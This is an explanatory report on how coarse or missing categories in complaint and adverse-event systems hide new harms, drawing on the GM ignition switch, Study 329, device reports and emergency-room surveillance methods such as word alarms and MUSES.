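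Occasionally a model invents a category that is not on its list. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) calls this "label hallucination" and found it in 8% of one model's answers on news topics. Developers usually remove such labels. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), which describes a large collection of mathematical texts, reassigned all invented labels to "other". In the eBay tests of Kasliwal and Singh, the largest model invented labels for 100 of 39,172 test examples, most of them plausible, such as "shipping-issue". eBay's production software changes labels that the model invents often to the nearest official topic or discards them.

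Cleaning up labels this way is reasonable for a database, and it loses little when the label is "shipping-issue". But if a model labeled Dana's complaint "voice cloning", the same step would change the label to "Fraud or scam", or delete it, before anyone saw it.

### Large categories hide small increases

Once complaints about a new harm are filed under old headings, they are hard to notice among everything else there. Disease surveillance has the same problem. *Detecting Previously Unseen Outbreaks with Novel Symptom Patterns* explains that surveillance programs commonly sort emergency-room cases into broad groups, such as "respiratory" or "fever", and look for places where a group is unusually large. A new infection may have symptoms so distinctive that they would stand out after a few cases. But those cases may fit no group, or they may go into a broad one, where a few extra cases are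 hard to notice. The paper proposes searching the free text instead, and researchers later tried this on New York data.

Dilution can hide dozens of complaints about a new harm. Suppose a category receives an average of 400 complaints a week. If complaints arrive independently and at a steady rate, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, or 20. If an agency sets an alarm at three standard deviations above the mean, it goes off at 460 complaints, a level that chance alone would reach in about 0.2% of weeks. A new harm has to add about 60 complaints in a week to set it off.

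If people spread their complaints about the same harm evenly over five such categories, each category needs 60 extra complaints to set off its alarm, or 300 in total. Five categories of 400 make 2,000 complaints a week, about as many as the CFPB received each week about checking and savings accounts in 2025, so the example is about the right size for Dana's case. Fewer than 300 extra complaints may be enough, because any one of the five categories might happen to have a busy week. With 200, the chance of at least one alarm is about 60%. An analyst who added the five categories together would need only about 134 extra complaints, but would have to know which five to add.

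If the harm had its own category, with a baseline of one complaint a week, six complaints in a week would be enough to stand out. Three standard deviations above a mean of one is only four, but a Poisson distribution is skewed at such low counts, so four or more complaints would arrive by chance about once a year. Six or more would arrive by chance in only about 0.06% of weeks.

Complaints are especially likely to scatter across categories when one cause has several effects. General Motors' faulty ignition switch stalled some cars and kept the airbags in others from inflating. Owners of cars with a defect like this will describe different problems.

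The Poisson assumption makes a new harm look easier for the agency to detect than it is. Real complaints come in bursts, because publicity or an organized campaign can produce hundreds at once. If these bursts doubled the standard deviation to 40, detecting the new harm would take 120 extra complaints in one category or 600 spread evenly over five.

### Misfiled reports train the next program

If people with Dana's story split 60 to 40 between "Managing an account" and "Fraud or scam", as in the earlier example, a well-calibrated program trained on their choices would give "Managing an account" a probability of about 60% and file every such complaint there. If the agency then trained a second program on the first one's codes, all of these complaints would have that heading in the training data, and the second program's confidence in it would approach 100%.

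Two warnings would disappear in the process. An analyst could no longer see that people with the same story had disagreed about which category it belonged in. And an 80% threshold would have sent these complaints to a person the first time, but not the second.

This can happen only where software assigns the codes and developers reuse them for training. At the CFPB, complainants choose their own headings. But Kasliwal and Singh describe training on labels from a large language model as standard industry practice. In their own system, GPT-4o labeled eBay conversations from a fixed list of topics, and smaller models learned from its labels. Experts checked the labels in several rounds, which should catch many ordinary errors. To get more examples of rare topics, the developers searched old conversations for ones that resembled a few sample messages, and added 10,000 of them. This is a good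 way to strengthen a rare topic, but it can be used only after somebody has named the topic.

Errors pass from one model to the next. Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSoc-4D*, had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label about 58,000 Bengali social media comments from fixed lists. On 500 comments that people also coded, the models missed about 80% of the ones people considered hateful. The researchers then trained more than 40 other models on the labels. Compared with the human coding, the best of these models had about 92% accuracy on hate speech and sarcasm, but a macro-F1 of about 0.44. A program that answered "No" to every comment would have done about as well. The instructions contributed to this by telling the labelers to answer "No" when unsure.

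People can create a similar loop when they revise a category scheme. Star quotes the rules of the Australian and New Zealand classification of occupations, which put an occupation under "not elsewhere classified" if too few people have it. She points out that this would make "Prime Minister" a residual category, and that a similar rule would do the same to rare cases of bubonic plague. The rule is sensible for a census, but it can keep a new kind of complaint from getting its own heading, because those complaints may not be counted separately until the heading exists.

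### Would a good "Other" category solve the problem?

An agency could add "Other" to every branch of its menu, keep that category small and have staff read the complaints filed there. This would probably help considerably. If "Other" normally receives 25 complaints a week, its standard deviation is 5, and an alarm needs 15 extra complaints. If people used it as rarely as Pew's respondents gave unlisted answers, about one in five of those with a new harm would choose it. The alarm would then go off after about 80 complaints about the new harm, which is far more than six but far fewer than 300.

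The benefit depends on "Other" staying small. If it received 400 complaints a week, about 320 people would have to suffer the new harm before the alarm went off, so the agency would do no better than if the harm were scattered across five ordinary categories. Residual categories do grow, as "Other debt" did at the CFPB. Star, citing her 1999 book with Geoffrey Bowker, warns that if residual answers pile up in one area of a large study, all the data in that area may become statistically useless.

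Regulators also can't tell from a rise in "Other" what caused it. Star's examples of residual headings include "None of the above" and "Incoherent". People may choose "None of the above" because their problem is new or because they are ashamed of it. "Incoherent" may mean that the person was ill, spoke another language or was tired of surveys. Only further investigation can separate these cases. Star observes that people usually treat residual categories as a convenient way to concentrate on their main problems, so they seldom investigate.

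Software doesn't reserve "Other" for new things either. A developer can train a classifier to recognize "Other" as one more category, but the classifier will then use it for complaints that resemble past ones in that category, and a new harm may not resemble them. How language models use "Other" depends much on their instructions. The models in the study by Kim and Jung rejected the listed options too rarely, while Pramanik and colleagues told theirs to use "Other" for unclear topics, and most of those models overused it. People put 291 of the 500 comments there, compared with 427 for ChatGPT, 441 for Grok and only 169 for Claude.

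A well-kept "Other" category therefore helps most with harms that fit nowhere, and much less with harms like Dana's, which partly fit several headings. Even when somebody notices and names a pattern among the leftover cases, the name may be too narrow. In the late 1970s, Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer previously found mainly in elderly men, began to appear in younger, otherwise healthy men in San Francisco. Most of the early patients were gay, and one of the first names for what is now called AIDS was "gay-related immune deficiency", or GRID. According to Star, cases among blood transfusion recipients and health care workers remained unexplained and "not elsewhere categorized" for several years.

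## Which hazards have wrong or missing categories hidden, and how often?

In 2003, drivers of some General Motors cars began to complain that their engines had shut off on the road. The ignition switch could slip from "run" to "accessory", sometimes because the driver's knee had brushed the keys. This shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. GM did not start recalling these cars until February 2014. By June 2015 it had recalled 8.7 million in the United States, and its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries.

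The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates vehicle defects and can require recalls, had received reports about the switch for more than ten years. Nobody there connected them, partly because of the agency's category schemes.

### Five reports of one defect

The reports below all concern the same switch and appear in *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015), an audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General.

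| Report | Contents | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's complaint, September 2003 | Saturn Ion shut off three times when the driver's knee hit the keys | "Unknown or Other" and "Exterior Lighting: Headlights: Switch" |
| GM field report, March 2005 | Chevrolet Cobalt stalled on a highway when a GM employee's knee hit the key holder | "Engine and Engine Cooling" |
| GM service bulletin, received February 2007 | Keys turning by accident, cars losing electrical systems | "Steering" |
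| GM field report, May 2007 | Pontiac Solstice shut off several times when a GM employee's knee hit items on the key ring | "Electrical" |
| GM report of a fatal crash, with documents received June 2007 | Cobalt hit trees and its air bags stayed shut | None of the listed systems, components or conditions |

GM chose the codes for the field reports and the bulletin, and each choice is defensible by itself. A stall involves the engine, an ignition switch is electrical, and the problem was, according to the bulletin, more likely when the car was turning. NHTSA's rules gave manufacturers only 24 codes for vehicles, none for the ignition, although the agency estimated that an average vehicle may have over 15,000 components. As a result, the records of one defect were diluted across several large headings.

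NHTSA did little to make the codes consistent. Its staff told the auditors that a manufacturer could file a faulty air bag part inside a seat under air bags, seats or the electrical system. When a manufacturer asked which code to use, NHTSA's analysts let the manufacturer decide. The staff also said that some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" in field reports to avoid filing them as fires. Manufacturers didn't have to report an incident that involved none of the listed components or conditions unless someone had claimed a death or injury.

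The driver's complaint from 2003 was misclassified for a different reason. NHTSA's scheme for consumer complaints was more detailed and had the right heading, "Electrical Systems: Ignition: Switch", but the contractors who entered the complaint chose the heading for a different switch. More detailed headings would not have prevented this mistake, and a longer list gives people more wrong headings to choose from.

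Suitable codes also existed for the fatal crash, since the manufacturers' list included air bags and electrical systems. The documents behind GM's report included an analysis by a Wisconsin state trooper, who wrote that the ignition switch seemed to have been in the accessory position and to have kept the air bags from opening. The trooper had searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints about 2005 Cobalts that switched off while moving, three of which mentioned a knee or leg touching the ignition or key chain. Someone outside the agency who suspected the switch could find the pattern in the narratives, regardless of how the complaints were coded.

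### 330 complaints a day

Consumer complaints were NHTSA's main source of leads. The online form asked people to choose up to three affected parts from a list of 18, which gave no definitions, even for unfamiliar terms such as "adaptive equipment". The employee who screened the complaints estimated that 50–75% of them named the wrong part and that about 25% contained too little information to judge whether there was a safety problem. These are one experienced person's estimates, but they are plausible because a driver whose car stalls seldom knows which part failed.

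This one employee looked at every complaint, nearly 78,000 in 2014, or about 330 per working day. He spent roughly half his time on other duties. If that left him four hours a day, he had about 44 seconds per complaint. He passed about 10% to eight advanced screeners for a closer look, and nothing ensured that anyone would look at the rest again.

The first screener forwarded most complaints about air bags that had failed to open, but gave engine problems a lower priority. The faulty switch caused both. A complaint about a crash in which the air bag failed to open therefore had a good chance of getting a second reader, while one about a car that had stalled on a highway and restarted probably did not. In 2013, NHTSA began to require advanced screeners to write notes on the complaints they reviewed. Between then and the recall, it received 926 complaints about the cars that GM would recall,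 and the first screener forwarded 27 of them, or 3%, compared with the usual 10%.

### Staff also missed clear reports

Miscoding can't be the whole explanation, because some reports described the defect exactly. In June 2005, a Cobalt owner sent NHTSA a copy of her letter to GM, in which she blamed the ignition switch for three stalls and called it "a safety/recall issue if there ever was one". In 2007, two NHTSA employees reviewed the trooper's report, and neither noted its conclusion about the switch. One of them, an air bag investigator, recorded that the car's power had been in accessory mode, but he decided that a long delay between the first and last impacts had kept the air bags from deploying.

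NHTSA's own crash investigators also reported in April 2007 that the switch might have cut power to the air bags. They told the auditors that they had sent their report to the defects office, but the office said its staff had not reviewed it.

That September, a screener proposed an investigation of air bag failures in Cobalts and Ions, citing 4 deaths, 11 injuries and 29 crashes. A panel declined in November without recording its reasons. Staff later said the panel had blamed unbelted drivers and cars leaving the road. In 2011, NHTSA compared 22 vehicles with possible air bag problems, and the Cobalt ranked fourth for fatal incidents and second for injuries. Although these data had an air bag code, they did not lead to an investigation.

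The staff's main problem here was a lack of knowledge. They did not fully understand when the air bags were supposed to open, and three screeners assigned to air bags had no training in them. If NHTSA had filed every complaint about the switch under "Ignition", an analyst would have seen that certain cars stalled, but someone would still have had to realize that the air bags in a stalled car might not work.

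But the headings did affect some of these decisions. At the November 2007 meeting, the air bag investigator argued against opening a case because Cobalts and Ions had about the same rate of air bag complaints as similar cars. In 2010 he found that the rate was falling, and a screener dropped the idea of reviving the proposal. Both comparisons left out the stalls, which had the same cause. The agency had also divided its staff by vehicle system. An advanced screener who reviewed the findings of another crash investigation in 2010 told the auditors that he would have noted only problems in his own area of engines, power trains and speed control.

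Other failures had nothing to do with categories. When the screener monitoring the air bag problem left in 2008, his division chief didn't assign it to anyone else. In 2012, GM switched to a file format that NHTSA's text-analysis program could not read. Partly as a result, NHTSA's staff read only one of 13 field reports on Cobalts that GM had coded as air bag problems and that the auditors thought might involve the switch.

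The categories were therefore one cause among several. They probably mattered most before 2007, when the agency had scattered complaints about stalls and no official document that connected the switch with the air bags. By mid-2007 it had two, and the main obstacle was that nobody understood or followed up on them.

### What NHTSA changed

NHTSA accepted all 17 of the inspector general's recommendations. Its administrator, Mark Rosekind, said that 28 screeners, analysts and investigators had received about 1.6 million records over ten years. He also promised that staff would look for links between a symptom in one vehicle system and a failure in another. This part of the response most directly addresses what went wrong with the switch.

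By November 2016, NHTSA had completed 12 of the recommendations, according to a letter to the Senate from the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2016). NHTSA's website now explained what to include in a complaint and let people attach up to five documents. Manufacturers had a template for field reports. Screeners had to consult crash investigations and manufacturers' data as well as complaints. If the person monitoring a problem left the agency, a division chief had to reassign it.

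Four of the five unfinished recommendations concerned the data that manufacturers code. The auditors had asked NHTSA to determine which of its statistical test results were significant enough to suggest a defect. NHTSA concluded that its data could not support such a standard, and the inspector general asked for the basis of that conclusion. If NHTSA was right, counting these codes could not reliably separate a defect from chance. None of the 17 recommendations called for a new list of codes.

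### Suicidal behavior coded as "emotional lability"

In the GM case, similar reports ended up under different headings. In a drug trial known as Study 329, most reports of suicidal behavior were grouped under one heading, but it concealed what they were.

SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), ran the trial from 1994 to 1998 with 275 depressed adolescents. For eight weeks they took paroxetine (sold as Paxil), the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo. In 2001, Martin Keller and colleagues published the results and described paroxetine as safe and effective for this age group. The protocol did not specify a dictionary for coding side effects, so the company used its own. It coded most suicidal thoughts and acts as "emotional lability", a term for rapidly changing moods, and it coded aggression as "hostility".

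Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, went back to the words that the trial's doctors had written down. They recoded them with MedDRA, the standard international dictionary for drug side effects, without knowing which treatment each patient had received. These are the numbers of patients with suicidal or self-injurious behavior in each count:

| Count | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
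|---|---|---|---|
| Article by Keller and colleagues | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's full trial report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2015 reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

Recoding doesn't fully explain the rise from 5 to 11, because the reanalysis also included the weeks in which patients were coming off the drug. Its authors also acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently, three in particular. But the rate on paroxetine was about five times the rate on placebo in both the published article and the reanalysis. In the article, this looked like a difference in moodiness.

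The article also had no heading for psychiatric side effects. It grouped them with headaches and dizziness under "nervous system", which had 115 events for paroxetine and 65 for placebo, a ratio of 1.8. Headaches and dizziness made up 54 of the paroxetine events and 50 of the placebo events. Without them, 61 and 15 events remain, a ratio of 4.1. Including these common, mostly minor symptoms made the difference in serious ones look smaller.

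The reasons the company recorded for patients leaving the trial early were similarly vague. It listed one overdose on paroxetine but nobody who had left because of suicidality, and it put six paroxetine patients under "intercurrent illness", meaning an illness that happened to occur during the trial. Le Noury and colleagues replaced that label with specific reasons and counted five paroxetine patients who had left because of suicidality.

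Some events never received a code because nobody copied them from the patients' original forms into the company's list, so better categories would not have recovered them. Le Noury and colleagues checked the forms of 93 patients. For the 31 on paroxetine, they found 159 side effects, while the company's list had 136.

Le Noury and colleagues disclose that two of the reanalysts had conflicts of interest. One had testified as an expert for people suing GSK over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid another to analyze documents for a class action over Study 329. Coding without knowing the treatments limits how much these ties could have affected the counts, and the reanalysts made their data available for others to check. GSK told them it did not consider the 2001 article false or misleading and said the article reflected its authors' honest views.

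Misleading labels also appeared in antidepressant trials other than Study 329. *Duty to Warn*, an article about the suicide warning on these drugs, cites Sharma and colleagues' review of company trial reports on four of them. The narratives in those reports made clear that some events labeled "emotional lability" or "worsening depression" were suicide attempts. "Worsening depression" may be the more misleading label, since it suggests that the patient's illness, rather than the drug, was the cause.

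### Menstrual changes after COVID-19 vaccination

Sometimes a form doesn't ask about a harm at all. In early 2021, people vaccinated against COVID-19 began to describe unexpected bleeding and changes in their periods. Neither vaccine trials nor follow-up surveys usually asked about menstruation.

One of those surveys was v-safe, a voluntary US program that regularly asked vaccinated people about their health and let them describe symptoms in their own words. In *Menstrual irregularities and vaginal bleeding after COVID-19 vaccination*, Wong, Heilig and colleagues (2022) found and classified reports of these symptoms in the free-text answers from December 2020 to January 2022. Those answers would not exist if v-safe had offered only checkboxes.

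The main US system for reporting vaccine side effects did not actively ask about menstrual cycles, yet more than 11,000 people had reported a menstrual problem to it by April 2022, according to *Covid-19 vaccination and menstrual cycle length in the Apple Women's Health Study*. The equivalent British system received more than 50,000 such reports. People also told their doctors and posted on social media about these problems, and the US National Institutes of Health funded research into a possible link between vaccination and menstrual changes.

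The lack of a question therefore did not hide this effect for long, at least not after a vaccination campaign that reached so many people, but mainly made it hard to measure. In the Pew experiment described earlier, people seldom gave an answer that was not on the list, so unprompted reports probably miss many cases. Publicity, by contrast, encourages people to report changes they would otherwise have ignored. Cycles also vary naturally, and these systems have no unvaccinated group for comparison, so their reports could not show that vaccines were the cause. Separate studies later found temporary increases in cycle length. If v-safe had asked about periods from the start, researchers would at least have known what share of respondents noticed a change.

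### How often do codes and narratives disagree?

Researchers have to compare many narratives with their codes to learn how common wrong codes are. *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (Lalani et al., 2021) makes this comparison for MAUDE, the main US database of medical device reports. Whoever files a report codes the event as a death, an injury, a malfunction or "other". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) routinely reviews every report coded as a death, but not every report in the other categories.

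A program searched almost three decades of reports for 62 terms that suggest a death, such as "patient died" or "patient expired". It found 290,141 reports, of which 151,145 had the code for death. The other 139,000 or so did not, but many of them were false alarms. (The word "expired", for example, can refer to a product's use-by date.) The researchers read a random sample of 1,000 reports without the death code and estimated that in 23% of the flagged ones the patient had in fact died. That implies about 31,552 reports of deaths under other headings. Their share of all the reported deaths is

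31,552 / (31,552 + 151,145) = 17%

About one reported death in six was therefore outside the category that the FDA reviews in full. The 17% has a fairly narrow margin of error (16–19%), but it could overstate or understate miscoding. The FDA requires the death code if the device may have contributed to the death or if the cause is unknown, so "malfunction" may have been the correct code when a patient clearly died of something else. But the search would have missed deaths that the narrative left out or described without any of the 62 terms. One of the researchers, Madris Kinard, also had an interest in the outcome. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported that she heads Device Events, the company that developed the software.

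More recent results suggest that some codes for death are wrong too. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, had a language model recode 1,841 MAUDE reports about devices that use AI, without access to the original codes. It assigned a different event type to 119 of them (6.5%). Human reviewers examined a sample of reports with disputed codes, and when they preferred one event type over the other, they chose the model's 88% of the time. The model assigned a different event type to five reports originally coded as deaths, and for three of these, all four reviewers agreed that the event was only a malfunction.

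MAUDE reports also have a code for what went wrong with the device, chosen from a list of 487. The model and the manufacturers chose different codes in more than 80% of the reports, and reviewers preferred the model's choice 74% of the time. Many of these differences were not ordinary errors. When a faulty ultrasound probe produced a bad picture, for example, manufacturers tended to choose "poor quality image" and the model "defective component", and both were true. An analyst who counted only one of these two codes would miss many of the faulty probes. Four event types are too few to describe a problem, but with 487 codes, two careful coders can easily make different choices.

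An average error rate can also hide a category that fails almost completely. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, health departments in and around Washington, DC, began sorting emergency-room visits into eight groups in order to detect bioterrorism early. Begier, Sockwell and colleagues (2003), in *The National Capitol Region's Emergency Department Syndromic Surveillance System*, coded 3,919 visits twice, first from the patient's complaint on arrival and then from the diagnosis at discharge. The two codes matched in 83% of visits. That is less impressive than it sounds, because most visits belonged in "other", and random codes in the same proportions would have matched 53% of the time. A statistic called kappa corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement:

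κ = (0.832 − 0.535) / (1 − 0.535) = 0.64

By convention, a kappa of 0.64 is good agreement. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, kappa was only 0.10. Doctors diagnosed sepsis in 18 patients, but the complaint on arrival had led to the same code for only one of them. Seven of the others were coded as "other", and ten were spread over five more groups. Agreement was also poor for the group meant to catch meningitis and botulism, where only two of the 13 visits that belonged there by diagnosis had the same code on arrival.

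These numbers are small and come from one coder and two hospitals over 14 days, but the cause is general. Patients with sepsis may report only a fever or confusion, so even a perfect coder could not have chosen the right group from their words. The system was least reliable for some of the rare, dangerous illnesses that most needed a quick response.

A second reading doesn't always make complaint records more accurate. NHTSA introduced its screeners' notes partly to correct inaccurate complaints. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, an internal review found that roughly half of the complaints had incorrect notes or lacked critical information. Screeners said writing the notes took a lot of time.

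The rates in these studies range from about 6% to well over half. Averaging them would be meaningless because they depend on how many categories there are, whether the person choosing the code knows what happened, and whether a vague code counts as a wrong one. Lalani and colleagues' figure is the most useful for a regulator because death is easy to recognize, the rule for coding it is strict, and the code determines what the FDA reviews.

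### Only known harms can be counted

All of these researchers knew what they were looking for. Lalani and colleagues used 62 search terms that all indicated death. The auditors examined NHTSA's files on the ignition switch after GM had identified the defect. Le Noury and colleagues had good reason to look for suicidal behavior, because the safety of paroxetine for young people had been in dispute for more than a decade. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD) within the Context of the Trial Reporting System* recounts that New York's attorney general sued GSK in 2004 for allegedly suppressing and misreporting trial data. *Signal detection of adverse events in medical devices using natural language processing* found a signal about pelvic mesh in Australian reports from three years before the product's withdrawal, but the researchers had chosen a device they already knew to be harmful.

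*Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters* (Segar, Lambeth and colleagues, 2026) searched the narratives of 6,930 MAUDE reports about catheters that treat an irregular heartbeat with electrical pulses, using keywords in 11 categories of harm taken from the medical literature. The search found no matching category for 2,745 reports (39.6%). About 100 of these had no usable text. The others may describe familiar problems in unexpected words, events that harmed nobody, or something new, and the keyword search can't distinguish these.

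The unexplained share was also large for an unusual design. Segar and colleagues sorted malfunction reports by type of hardware failure, and for one catheter that combines two kinds of energy, 17 of 53 reports (32%) fitted none of the specific types. They suggest that the list suited the more common basket-shaped catheters and left out some of the ways this one fails. Seventeen reports are weak evidence, but a list based on older designs would probably fit a new one poorly.

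Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many items a search has missed by comparing two independent searches. Suppose one reader finds 40 reports of a hazard, another finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The second reader found half of the first reader's reports, so she probably found about half of all the reports, which makes the total about 100. This works only if each reader could have recognized the reports the other found. If neither has thought of a hazard, both will overlook reports of it, and the estimate won't include them.

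The known cases can't show how often categories hide hazards, because they include only hazards that somebody eventually noticed. Nobody knows how many harms have no category of their own, but every report of such a harm is filed under another category or a residual one, so its miscoding rate is 100% by definition.

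## Can software find harms that have no category yet?

Agencies usually add a category for a new harm after people have suffered it. *School Daze* (Hamby, Pomary and colleagues, 2014) describes how two chemical exposure events led New Jersey to add a category to the system that monitors its emergency rooms. Software might shorten this delay by searching complaint narratives for unusual patterns, regardless of how the complaints were coded. The main methods are alerts for unusual words, topic models, scan statistics and clustering with language models.

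Much of the testing has used emergency-room records. The narrative in these records is the "chief complaint", a few words a triage nurse types when a patient arrives, such as "cough and nasal congestion × 2 days".

### Alarms on unusual words

The simplest method compares each word's current count with its count in the recent past. Burkom, Elbert and colleagues (2014), in *A Term-based Approach to Asyndromic Determination of Significant Case Clusters*, tried this on seven years of records from 15 hospitals in the Washington, DC, area. Their program pools the complaints from an eight-hour block and compares each word's frequency with a 30-day baseline that ends a week before the block, so that the first days of an outbreak don't raise the baseline. Fisher's exact test then gives the probability that chance alone would produce a count that high.

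Suppose the word "voice" appeared in 40 of last month's 8,000 complaints about checking and savings accounts, and in 25 of this week's 2,000. At last month's rate, only 10 of this week's complaints would have contained it. By Fisher's test, the probability of such an increase by chance is about 0.05%. So 15 extra complaints could be enough to expose the fraud against Dana, whatever headings people had chosen. Counting by category would take 60 extra complaints if they all fell in a single category of 400, or 300 if they were spread over five.

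But the program tests every word. If the complaints contain 5,000 different words and each has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm each week, two or three will set one off in a typical week. The victims also have to use the same word. If some write "voice", others "deepfake" and others "AI", each count rises less.

*Jurisdictional Usage of the New ESSENCE Word Alert Feature* (Loschen, Burkom and Atrubin, 2017) reports that Florida's health department has used word alarms since June 2016. The alarms picked up "Disaster", "Shelter" and "Fireworks", which belonged to no existing category. They also picked up "Zyka", a misspelling of Zika, and "GLF", an abbreviation for a ground-level fall. First-person phrases led staff to discover that some hospitals let patients type their own complaints at kiosks or on their phones. Loschen and colleagues think that finding new spellings and abbreviations may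 matter more than the alarms' original purpose, because it keeps the existing categories up to date. Word alarms detect changes in language, and new harms are only one cause of such changes.

Misspellings are a particular problem. Neill's slides, *Pre-syndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats*, list about 60 variants of "vomit" and "vomiting" that each appeared more than 15 times in New York's records. Florida's users can set the program to ignore certain words, which reduces the clutter, but they have to guess which words will never matter.

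### Topic models tend to rediscover the headings

A topic model looks for words that occur together. In the most common type, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a topic is a list of probabilities for words, and each text is a mixture of topics. The program first assigns every word in every text to a topic at random. It then goes through the words again and again and reassigns each one, with a probability proportional to

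(how common the word is in the topic) × (how common the topic is in the text)

After many rounds, the program groups "vomiting", "nausea" and "diarrhea" in one topic and "cough" and "breath" in another, although nobody gave it definitions of these words.

*Predictive Analysis of CFPB Consumer Complaints Using Machine Learning* (2024) applied LDA to 1.7 million CFPB narratives. The topics it highlights are credit reporting, banking and loans, and mortgages, which the CFPB's product menu already separates. This is expected because LDA produces the topics that best summarize the whole collection. A few hundred complaints about copied voices would have almost no influence on that summary.

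Wang and colleagues used LDA topics to help predict which complaints would win money. They describe earlier work by Bastani and colleagues that tracked how topics in CFPB complaints changed over time, which is closer to what a regulator needs. At the Federal Reserve Board, Bloom (2019) set out to identify emerging risks. Bloom used unredacted CFPB narratives because the Board had only about 20,000 complaints of its own, while the CFPB had more than a million.

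### MUSES separates new topics from old ones

*Presyndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats* (Nobles, Lall and colleagues, 2022) adapts the topic model to detect new patterns in complaints. Its system, MUSES (multidimensional semantic scan), first learns 25 ordinary topics from past emergency-room complaints. It then holds these fixed and learns 25 "emerging" topics from only the last three hours of complaints. Because the fixed topics already account for common word combinations, the emerging ones consist mostly of new words and of familiar words in new combinations. MUSES then assigns each complaint to the topic, fixed or emerging, that fits it best.

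Next, MUSES scans for groups of patients in which an emerging topic is unusually common. It tries each topic with the last one, two or three hours, with each of 53 hospitals or all of them together, and with men, women or both. That makes 25 × 3 × 54 × 3 = 12,150 groups, and MUSES also tries every range of neighboring age groups. If a group has C cases and the expected number is B, its score is

F = C ln(C/B) + B − C

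when C is greater than B, and zero otherwise. MUSES estimates B from the previous 28 days, giving equal weight to the average for that hour of the day and the average for all other hours.

On November 28, 2014, nine people arrived at one hospital within 17 minutes, nearly all of them reporting that they had drunk tainted coffee. If the expected number of such cases was 0.1 (an invented figure), the score is 9 ln(90) + 0.1 − 9 = 31.6. If the health department had instead counted the nine people in a broad category for stomach illness, along with the 10 patients it expected there, those other patients would have diluted the cluster and lowered the score to 19 ln(1.9) + 10 − 19 = 3.2.

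With so many groups, some will score highly by chance, so MUSES uses a randomization test. In a typical test, the program generates many artificial data sets with no real clusters, scans each one the same way and records its highest score. A cluster in the real data is significant at the 5% level if its score exceeds the highest score in 95% of the artificial sets. This corrects for the number of groups because the program searches just as many in the artificial data.

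The weak point is how MUSES assigns complaints to topics. It normally scans only the emerging topics, so it misses a new illness whose description best fits an old topic. Nobles and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest scanning the old topics too, or running MUSES alongside ordinary surveillance.

### How New York's epidemiologists rated the clusters

Nobles and colleagues ran MUSES and a keyword method on more than 28 million emergency visits in New York City from 2010 to 2016. Epidemiologists at the city's health department then rated the 500 highest-scoring clusters from each method, using a shuffled list that didn't show which method had found each cluster.

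| | MUSES | Keyword method |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful clusters in the top 500 | 320 (64%) | 246 (49%) |
| Highly relevant clusters in the top 200 | 26 | 17 |
| Clusters to read in order to find 100 meaningful ones | 159 | 225 |

MUSES was clearly better than the keyword method, but "meaningful" is a low standard, requiring only that the patients had something in common. Of MUSES's top 200 clusters, 102 were meaningful but not relevant to the department, including 28 about motor vehicle accidents and 8 about alcohol intoxication. Another 72 were not meaningful. An epidemiologist rated only 26, or 13%, as highly relevant, meaning potentially worth investigating. The test did not establish how many of the 26 were real hazards, or how many outbreaks both methods missed.

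### Staff feedback helps, but "ignore" labels carry a risk

A later version of MUSES lets staff mark a topic "to monitor" or "to ignore". MUSES adds both kinds to its fixed topics but scans only those marked "to monitor". In a second blinded test, epidemiologists rated each day's five highest-scoring clusters from this version and from one without feedback, over about nine months of data from 2016. The version with feedback found 49 highly relevant clusters, and the other found 32.

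Most of that gain came from topics the staff already knew about. Of the 49 clusters found with feedback, 18 came from monitored topics and 31 from emerging ones, about as many as the 32 found without feedback. But feedback increased the number of kinds of event from 18 to 24. The additions included a cluster of four children and an adult exposed to lead paint.

Labels also spared the staff a lot of reading. The version with feedback presented only three clusters similar to those that staff had marked "to ignore", compared with 78 for the version without feedback. But suppose staff had told MUSES to ignore alcohol intoxication, and a bar then served drinks contaminated with methanol, a poison. The nurses might well type "intoxicated" or "drunk, vomiting", and MUSES would probably assign these complaints to the ignored topic and never scan them.

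The experiment gives little sign that this happened. The version with feedback missed three kinds of event that the version without it found, with one cluster of each: a chemical exposure, patients who needed dialysis and patients who needed medication refills. But it also found nine kinds that the other version missed. It is unclear whether the ignore labels caused the three omissions, but on balance the feedback clearly helped. Still, nine months is a short time to encounter a rare hazard that looks like a common one, and the count of avoided clusters can't show whether the labels hid such a hazard, because it included only clusters that staff again considered ignorable.

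### Scanning diagnosis codes instead of words

New York's health department has also tried a method that keeps the category scheme but searches all of it. *Asyndromic Surveillance of New York City Emergency Department Diagnoses* describes a tree-temporal scan of the diagnosis codes that hospitals assign. The codes form a tree whose leaves are specific diagnoses and whose branches are groups of related diseases. According to *Applying prospective tree-temporal scan statistics to genomic surveillance data*, US agencies already use such scans to detect unexpected side effects of drugs and vaccines. *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* explains that the method tests single leaves, such as paralytic ileus (a bowel that has stopped moving), and whole branches, such as diseases of the digestive system. It then corrects for the number of tests.

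Suppose three neighboring codes normally receive 100 patients a week each, and a new illness adds 20 to each of them. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, each rise is two standard deviations, which is unremarkable. The count for the branch containing all three codes rises from 300 to 360, about 3.5 standard deviations. An analyst therefore doesn't need to know in advance which codes to add together, as long as they are on the same branch.

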